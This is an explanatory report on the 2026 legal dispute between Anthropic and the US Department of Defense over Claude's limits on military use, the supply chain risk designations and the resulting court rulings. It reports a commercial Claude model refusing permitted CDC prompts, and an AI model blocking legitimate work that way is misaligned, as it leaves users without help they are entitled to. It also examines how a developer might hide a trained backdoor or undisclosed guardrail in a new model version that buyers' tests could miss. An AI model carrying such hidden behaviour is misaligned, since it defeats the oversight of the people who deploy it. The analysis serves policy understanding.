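# When a Military Supplier Limits How Its AI May Be Used: Security Risk or Policy Choice

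## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy artificial intelligence from commercial companies, and some of those companies attach conditions to the sale. In 2026 two such conditions led to a public dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense (the Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets US officials exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

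The dispute is about whether a supplier that forbids certain military uses of its AI has made a policy choice or has become a danger to the buyer's own systems. If it has made a policy choice, the Department may accept the limits or end its own dealings with the company and buy elsewhere. If the company is a danger, the Department may also use its security powers to keep it out of other firms' defence contracts.

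Those who see a security risk argue first that a supplier should not control military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier on which the military depends creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued that federal law and Department policy already bar the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Beyond that, he told CBS News, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (quoted in Michigan Public's *President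 Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic answers that it openly declined to sell two uses and left the rest to the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the Department makes military decisions, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that today's models cannot safely perform some uses. Judge Rita Lin recounted that statement in the California ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company added in a blog post, quoted in The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*, that a supply chain designation was "historically reserved for US adversaries".

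### How a commercial model reaches a military user

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge quantities of text and uses them to answer questions, write software or, when given access to other programs, carry out tasks on its own. Training produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds to a user's input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Changing how it behaves requires changing the weights, the instructions it receives or the software around it.

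A military user may never deal with the developer. Anthropic trains Claude and hands over a finished version, which a cloud provider runs on computers the government has approved for its data. A prime contractor, meaning a company that contracts directly with the government, may then build the model into a larger product for the agency's staff to use. For example, The Next Web (2026), citing CNBC, reported in March 2026 that Claude was a main tool in the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military operators in the Middle East used to manage data for their operations.

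Because of this chain, the Department could have stopped buying directly from Anthropic and still had Claude in products it bought from other companies. Both exclusion powers that Hegseth used also cover subcontractors.

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers may not do with its model. Customers accept it by contract, as did the companies through whose platforms the Department accessed Claude. From March 2025, the Department used Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security customers. By January 2026, the policy for Department work was less restrictive than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

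The usage policy is one of three ways Anthropic controls how Claude is used. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow certain principles and decline certain tasks, and its commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Training affects what the model will do, not just what the customer has promised, and the two courts emphasized different controls. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Department. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model itself.

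### Terms

Much of the argument depends on keeping a few terms apart.

- A usage restriction is a contract term in which a supplier forbids certain uses of its product. It does not by itself change how the product works.
- An "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Hegseth's own memorandum has "any lawful use", which means the same.
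- A refusal is an open decision by a supplier not to sell, support or permit a use. The buyer knows of it and can plan around it.
- Sabotage is a deliberate act, usually hidden, that makes a delivered system fail or behave in ways its owner did not agree to.
- A national security system is an information system that serves intelligence work or the command and control of forces, or that forms an integral part of a weapon.
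- Supply chain risk is a legal label with two separate definitions. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is the Department's own exclusion power, and Congress wrote it around what an "adversary" may do to a national security system. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. It is open to other agencies too, and there Congress wrote "any person".
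- A designation is a formal decision that a supplier presents a supply chain risk, with the exclusion that follows.

### From first use to the break

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency cleared Anthropic to support classified projects at the Top Secret level. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In July the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's terms for the Department contained both restrictions throughout this period. According to the California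 ruling, there is no record of the Department identifying a supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. According to the court record, its terms for the Department had always included these two, which "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

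Neither phrase is self-explanatory. Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, illustrated the second with an example from the case file, a model that picks out a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike. He shortened the first to "domestic surveillance", which is broader than Anthropic's wording because much domestic surveillance is not mass surveillance. Anthropic gave practical as well as moral reasons for its limits. Amodei told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

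From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* of 9 January, Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Michigan Public reported that by late February OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to allow lawful use without further limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that he shared Anthropic's red lines.

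Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

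The government answered on social media before the deadline passed. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

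Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment, the Michael memo, on 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth made two designations, one under section 3252 and one under section 4713. Anthropic received notice of both on 4 March, but the reasoning came later. According to its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), it received the section 4713 determination on 19 March. It learned the contents of the section 3252 determination only after it had sued.

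The Department's chief information officer then told its leadership in a memorandum to remove Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days. Judge Lin, citing the memorandum's pages in the official record, dated it 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. The earlier date is better supported, and using the later one would only move the deadline from 1 to 2 September.

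### The two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress had provided two routes to court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company contesting a section 4713 exclusion must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, together with the orders of 27 February, in the federal trial court in northern California.

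The first ruling came in the California case. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. She blocked the 27 February orders and the section 3252 designation, restoring the situation that existed before them. She did not require the Department to use Claude, and she left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

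Her injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation too, and a three-judge panel refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The court agreed to hear the case quickly and heard argument on 19 May.

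On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252, that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, and that officials had denied it a fair chance to respond. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the government on the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk and had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate statutes.

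### What each measure forbids, and to whom

The public orders of 27 February went much further than either designation and caused much of the early alarm among contractors. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar defence contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

| Measure | Whom it binds and what it forbids | What it leaves open | Position in December 2026 |
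|---|---|---|---|
| Public orders of 27 February | Federal agencies: any use of Anthropic's technology. Companies that do business with the military: any commercial activity with Anthropic | A phase-out of up to six months | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic: supplying products or services, as contractor or subcontractor, for the Department's national security systems | Work for other agencies; contractors' commercial work | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
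| Section 4713 designation | The Department: contracts with Anthropic for covered information technology. Its contractors: subcontracts that use Anthropic for Department work | Work for other agencies; contractors' commercial work | In force; upheld on 25 September |

The limits on contractors are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. They said it did not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for one of the Department's national security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They added that the Department could still forbid such use, but only under some other authority.

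Those concessions apply only to section 3252. The D.C. Circuit described section 4713 as giving a power to bar subcontracts that use the supplier for an agency's work, and a programmer's ordinary Claude subscription is not obviously a subcontract. News reports and the Department's instructions describe a broader ban. Space War reported in March that contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Department, and MeriTalk reported in April that they could not use it in that work. The chief information officer's memorandum applied the ban to all contracts with defence industry partners. A cautious contractor would follow the broader reading, even if the statute requires less.

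### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's victory in August did not bring Claude back into the Department. In early September, Michael announced that the company was still a designated supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). He was right to the extent that the section 4713 designation remained after Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. BBC News reported on 5 October that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in the Maven Smart System.

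The section 4713 case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had handed the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse based the prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample. A complete win would lift the ban on prime contractors using Anthropic in their Department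 work, but it would not oblige the Department to buy Claude again.

In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The D.C. Circuit has since ruled, though the rehearing petition could still undo its decision. Judge Lin's final judgment has since superseded the March injunction, and the appeal of the injunction does not by itself bring that judgment before the Ninth Circuit.

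## Separating refusal from sabotage in a supplier's conduct

Nobody disputes that Anthropic refused two uses of Claude. The Department's case for excluding the company is based on what Anthropic might do next. A supplier that objects to a use can respond in at least five ways, with very different consequences for a military user.

| What the supplier does | Is it disclosed? | Can the buyer detect it? | Can the buyer plan around it? | Who bears the harm if it happens mid-operation? |
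|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids a use by contract | Yes, in the terms | Yes, by reading them | Yes, before signing | Usually nobody directly, because the model keeps working; a buyer that obeys the limit goes without that use |
| Trains a model to decline some requests | Sometimes, and rarely in full | Yes, when a request fails; testing can find many cases earlier | Only for the refusals it knows about | The user and anyone relying on the answer |
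| Withdraws service or support openly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the notice is longer than the time needed to switch | The buyer's forces, if the notice is too short |
| Switches off or degrades a system in use | Not necessarily | A shutdown at once; a slow decline perhaps late | Only by keeping a backup | The buyer's forces, and civilians near the fighting |
| Alters a model secretly | No | Perhaps, by testing | Barely; a second model can help to check the first | The same people, who may not know that the model is at fault |

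A contractual ban and an announced withdrawal are refusals. Deliberately shutting down a delivered system, or secretly altering one, is sabotage unless the owner agreed to it beforehand. Training a model to decline certain requests is a refusal if the supplier tells the buyer which requests it will decline, but it is sabotage if the supplier sells the model as unrestricted and hides the block, however good its reasons. If a model declines a request that its developer never meant it to decline, that is a defect.

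Government lawyers repeatedly cited an incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Those refusals look like a defect. According to Parloff's live account of the California hearing on 30 July, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that a guardrail had blocked a permitted use and that the Department of War feared the same failure where lives were at stake. That is a fair worry about any model with trained refusals. But Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. Claude Gov exists partly to avoid such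 failures. Anthropic trains it to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic also built its two disputed limits into the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic applied them through both its contract terms and safeguards in Claude. Judge Lin found that the usage policy for Department work was "a purely contractual limit". These statements can both be true, because she was describing the policy, and training is a separate control. In an emergency, a commander can breach a contract and deal with the legal dispute later, but can't get an answer from a model that declines to give one.

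### An open act can still do harm

Suppose a command post is using a supplier's model to sort incoming reports, and the supplier announces at noon that it will end its service at one o'clock. The supplier has hidden nothing, but the staff can do very little with an hour's warning.

Michael has described a similar fear. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported his account of the weeks after the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael recalled wondering "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. Any of these could happen without a hostile supplier. His remedy was to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google on identical terms because, he said, "I need redundancy".

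When a supplier withdraws openly, the buyer needs to compare the notice period with the time needed to replace the product. Hegseth allowed six months for the change, and the Department took about seven to stop using Claude. Even with open notice, a supplier that left after thirty days might still have left a gap of several months, although an urgent switch could have gone faster than a planned one.

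On 26 February Anthropic publicly repeated an offer Amodei had already made to Michael by email, to help the Department move to another supplier. It promised to avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions" and said its models would remain available on the terms it had proposed "for as long as required". The Department would have had to accept the two restrictions in the meantime, and a promise in an email or a press statement is weaker than a contractual duty. Still, Anthropic offered a gradual withdrawal before the government had announced any penalty.

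### The four steps in the Michael memo

The Michael memo describes a risk that grew from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat". Michael identified four steps: terms of service stricter than the law, a demand for an approval role in operations, hostility through the press, and questions about a use of Claude during active operations. He warned that Anthropic might disable its technology, or change the model's behaviour during fighting, if it felt the Department had crossed its red lines. The four steps all concern things Anthropic said or asked for, while the warning concerns shutdown and secret alteration.

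#### Terms stricter than the law

The first step accurately describes Anthropic's terms, which did forbid things that the law may allow. But neither limit was new, and the company was giving up most of its others. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the remaining proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic later said that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. That statement is weak evidence, because Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses Claude. But Judge Lin recorded no example from the Department, which does have that information, of a mission that the limits had obstructed.

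The government has given two accounts of why the terms mattered, and they are hard to reconcile. In March its lawyers told the California court that if Anthropic had agreed to the "all lawful uses" clause, "the challenged actions would not have occurred", a passage that Anthropic quoted in its appeal. Later in the case they said that the Department feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights. Signing the clause would not have stopped Anthropic from tampering with its own model, so if signing would have ended the matter, the Department was mainly worried about refusal. The government could answer that the refusal was a sign that Anthropic could not be trusted, and that signing would have shown otherwise. That answer depends on how much one can infer from an open objection.

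#### The alleged approval role

Michael's memo gave no source for the claim that Anthropic had demanded an approval role "in the operational decision chain". In a court declaration three weeks later, on 24 March, he cited a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him there that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role and says it proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

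Press accounts differ on what seems to be the same conversation. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States because of its ban on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Department to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said that Anthropic had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the first version "patently false" and said that every draft Anthropic had proposed would have allowed missile defence. In a defence official's version, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January.

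Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei may have offered a standing exception for missile defence and also told the Department to call about cases that nobody had foreseen. Michael told Pirate Wires about another scenario, in which hundreds of drones attack a base while its personnel are asleep and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. Anthropic granted an exception for that scenario, but Michael complained that he then had to imagine every future emergency that might need its own exception. A Pentagon official similarly told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception."

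That is a good reason to reject such a term, or to insist on settling the exceptions in advance, but it is poor evidence of a danger to the Department's systems. Even on Michael's account, the duty to call would have been contractual. An officer who skipped the call would have put the Department in breach, but skipping it would not have switched Claude off. The harm would have come from the delay while an officer made the call the contract required.

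#### Hostility through the press

Talking to reporters does not alter a delivered system, so the third step could matter only as evidence of motive. Both sides aired the dispute in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that touched on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the New York Times an interview on 12 February. News reports in the same weeks quoted Hegseth saying that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei's harshest words came in an internal memorandum, which accused OpenAI and the Department of "just straight up lies" about their own agreement. It leaked on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the government had known of it before the leak. She described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

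#### The question about the Venezuela operation

The fourth step is the most serious because it concerns a real operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its contract with the prime contractor plainly allowed. In a declaration of 17 March, he explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the Department's operations. Judge Lin's ruling does not name the operation or the vendor. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's opinion cites press reports that Anthropic itself had put into the record. They said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the Maduro raid. Albergotti reported that a senior Palantir executive took the inquiry as disapproval and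 alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern and, as Ma reported, called the inquiry routine.

The executive's question remains unknown. At the July hearing, according to Parloff, Judge Lin pressed Harlow on whether it might have been a practical question about whether Claude suited the task. Harlow said that the record ruled this out and that the executive had questioned the propriety of the use, but that the details were not suitable for the public record. In her ruling, Lin found instead that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability, about morality or law, or about something else.

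Even the timing of the question is unclear. Michael said it came "during a time of active military operations", whereas Ma reported that Anthropic asked after the raid. A question asked afterwards could not have endangered that raid, although it might have worried officials about the next one.

It is undisputed that Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Department before the designations that the company had no objection to it. The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless counted the episode among the Department's reasons. According to Bot Mutiny, the court quoted Michael's view that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. An assurance from the chief executive does not remove such doubts completely, but it does answer the specific concern, and a buyer that sets it aside should be able to explain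 why.

The dates also fit poorly with a steadily rising threat. If the operation was the raid of 3 January, the executive's question probably came before most of the press statements that the memo lists ahead of it. The Department then negotiated for two more months, and Judge Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the talks became public. Michael did react to the question by looking for other suppliers, but that fits a worry about depending on one company better than a belief that it was planning sabotage.

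### From open objection to secret sabotage

None of the four steps is an act of sabotage, and by August the government had identified no attempt by Anthropic to interfere with an operation. Its case therefore depends on inferring that a company that objects this strongly in public might act on its objection in secret. Judge Lin called this an "inferential leap" that the government had not explained, though there is a better case for the inference than the one the memo made.

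The argument for suspecting sabotage begins with the supplier's convictions. Anthropic told the California court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. People sometimes break rules over matters of conscience, and a company that believes a use of its product will kill innocent people has a stronger motive to interfere than one that only wants to be paid.

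Anthropic also has the access that a saboteur would need, because it trains every new version of Claude. Parloff reported Harlow's comparison with a rifle, which the Department can take apart to check that it was built to specification. No one can inspect a large model in that way, and the Department will keep needing newer ones. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. Michael said on the podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to give false answers on purpose. The harm could be great enough that a careful buyer would act on even a small probability of sabotage.

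The argument is stronger without the claim of deliberate sabotage. Semafor reported that Michael told the same podcast he did not want the weapons maker Lockheed Martin designing arms with a model that had a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". (The constitution is Anthropic's statement of the principles it trains Claude to follow.) Training could introduce such a bias without anyone intending harm. Judge Katsas made a similar point at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he asked Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, since the Department would still be left with an unpredictable model. This concern about quality and disclosure is reasonable, but it applies to every developer of large models and does not support the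 claim that Anthropic is hostile.

The main opposing argument is that a real saboteur would have accepted "all lawful uses", since doing so would have kept Anthropic inside the Department's systems with a larger role and less suspicion. By objecting, the company drew attention to itself and lost its access. Anthropic made this argument to the appeals court, and its lawyer Michael Mongan repeated it in California. Judge Henderson was also unpersuaded by the memo and said at the May hearing that she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness".

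The argument works well against the idea of a planned infiltration, but less well against the possibility that a company objects in good faith, loses, and is later tempted to commit sabotage. It also doesn't address a single employee who tampers with a model against the company's wishes. Such an employee could work at any AI laboratory, and a company's public position reveals little about them.

Anthropic may well be more likely to interfere than a supplier with no views about war, because it has a motive. But it looks safer than a supplier that shares its views and signs without voicing them, because it has shown what it does when it disagrees. It stated its limits, negotiated over them, granted exceptions, and offered to help its customer leave. The government infers a risk from Anthropic's convictions and ignores this conduct. That also gives other suppliers a reason to keep their objections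 to themselves, which would deprive the Department of the warning it most needs.

The inference also reaches too many companies. *Anthropic vs. DoW #5*, a commentary strongly critical of the government, argued that on this reasoning any AI vendor that sets ethical conditions, including OpenAI, becomes a sabotage risk. Harlow conceded at the July hearing that a general lack of trust is not enough and that the Department needs "articulable facts". The facts he offered were largely those in the memo, plus the CDC case and the company's internal hostility to the Department's leaders. Judge Lin asked whether a drone maker could also slip a self-destruct function into its next shipment. Harlow replied that AI differs even from ordinary software because of its size and opacity. That may justify closer checks on AI suppliers in general, but it is not a reason to single out the one that objected.

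Anthropic's conduct does give reason to expect more open refusals. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the D.C. Circuit, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. A company that judges uses by what its models can safely do may well add limits as the models change. During these negotiations, though, Anthropic had been removing restrictions.

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which would have made secret resistance more likely. The Department would have depended on a company that still objected but could no longer openly withdraw. Anthropic would have kept training the model, and the Department would have had to rely on its own tests to find any change the company chose not to disclose.

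## Checking whether the supplier could disable or alter the model

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could shut down the model or change its behaviour in mid-operation, that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced", and that the Department would be operating a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". These are engineering claims, and most of them depend on how Claude runs after Anthropic has delivered it. Michael did not explain how any of this would work, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's file that even outlined how Anthropic could interfere with the model.

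### How Claude Gov runs after delivery

Most of the evidence comes from a written declaration to the California court by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He stated that Anthropic provides a finished model to the Department or to a prime contractor and plays no other part in deploying it. The model's weights do not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot alter the running model, shut it down or see users' prompts. The monitor that scores prompts for risk does not give Anthropic access either.

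To change Claude, Anthropic also has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. The Department and the cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations before approving each replacement. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work, though it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

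Ramasamy works for one of the parties, and no outsider can inspect a classified network to check what he said. The government could have checked, because the models run on the Department's systems, but it submitted nothing to contradict him. Its lawyers used his description of the testing in their argument. Judge Lin treated his declaration as technical background and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it. His account is good evidence of what Anthropic can do to a model the Department has already installed, but not of how many faults the tests would miss.

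### Remote shutdown

A developer can switch off a model remotely if the model runs on computers the developer controls or has to contact the developer to keep working. Anthropic's commercial customers saw this happen in June 2026, when the US government told the company to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To make sure it complied, Anthropic cut off every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

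Claude Gov does not depend on Anthropic in this way once it is on the Department's systems, and the government stopped arguing that it did. On 17 March Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration covered only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They cited no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model in use, and Judge Lin took this as a concession that the fear had been "entirely unfounded".

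Her finding covers only models on the Department's systems. Some defence contractors use Claude through programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another, and some of those connections may lead to a service that Anthropic could turn off. Losing the service would delay a contractor's work, but it would disable a weapon only if the finished weapon still needed the connection. The Department can find that out by asking each contractor where the model runs.

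Once a model has been delivered, the company that runs the computers can cut off service more easily than the company that trained the model. A cloud provider could stop Claude Gov by accident or on purpose, and the Department would still face that risk if it replaced Claude with another model on the same cloud.

### Back doors and drift

In computer security, a back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. AI researchers also use the term for a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the model receives a particular input. Michael did not make clear in his memo which he meant.

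Ramasamy's evidence resolves the concern about outside access, at least by Anthropic, because the company has no way into the deployed model. Michael's second declaration also mentioned an audit of the Department's existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". The government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing. But such an audit could easily miss a trained behaviour, because the behaviour is mixed into the weights with everything else the model has learned, and there is no separate piece of code for an auditor to find.

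Michael used "drift" to mean that Claude might get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. That can happen to an AI system that keeps learning while people use it, but Claude Gov does not. New data can change its weights only if Anthropic trains a replacement, which has to pass the Department's tests before anyone uses it.

A fixed model can still become less useful. If an enemy adopts new equipment or new code words, a model trained before the change may misread reports about them. A contractor can also change the model's answers, without changing its weights, by altering the instructions, documents or software around it. The Department therefore has good reason to repeat its tests after deployment. But neither problem gives Anthropic any control over the model, and both would affect any other supplier's model.

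### New versions and the "black box"

The only claim not ruled out is that Anthropic could make a hidden change during training, before delivery. Nobody can read a large model's weights as a list of rules, so even a buyer with a full copy has to learn what the model does mainly by testing it.

This became the government's main technical argument in California. Its lawyers argued that AI is opaque enough for a supplier to slip what Michael had called an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" into a new version. They no longer claimed that Anthropic had any technical ability other developers lacked.

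Judge Lin said that the Department already tests each model in the situations where it plans to use it, and that the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a weakness Anthropic had introduced. She added that the Department decides when to install a new version, so a worry about future models was not an emergency. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar made a similar argument at the appeals court in May, saying that the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

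The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with how Anthropic makes Claude than with who controls it after delivery. Judge Katsas noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on its constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described this as teaching principles that include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". A model with those principles might not readily perform a lawful surveillance task, even if nobody at Anthropic intended this. Katsas also held that the Department had reason to fear a deliberate change. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing security functions that the Department considers authorised and necessary.

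Because the weights of a delivered model are fixed, Anthropic could make such a change only in a new version. The Department could keep a version it had already approved, but it would fall further behind each year. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, and Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it around that time. An agency that wants a newer model's abilities has to accept a new set of weights, which the developer shaped in training.

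Judge Lin's answers show that Anthropic could not force an altered model on the Department in the middle of a campaign, but they leave open whether the Department would notice a well-hidden change before approving the next version. She counted the lack of evidence against the government, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Department's prediction as reasonable.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

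The D.C. Circuit majority also relied on past incidents, writing that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Judge Lin described only one such episode, the commercial model's refusals at the CDC in 2025.

Her ruling does not say which prompts Claude refused. Claude may have refused them because Anthropic trains it not to help anyone make biological weapons, and some of a disease agency's ordinary questions about dangerous germs resemble requests for such help. Restrictions that suit the general public can hinder a specialist's work, and the developer and the agency might not foresee the problem. This supports the majority's view that a model with trained restrictions can be hard to predict.

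The repair also took time. Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved" in an email to the Department during the contract talks. The emails from those talks began on 4 December 2025, so the repair was still unfinished in December or later. A public health agency can wait for a fix more easily than a unit under fire can.

The incident is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which is a different model. Testing is also good at finding this kind of failure. If Claude had refused one typical CDC prompt in a hundred, a trial of 300 such prompts would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one refusal.

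### How much a clean test result can establish

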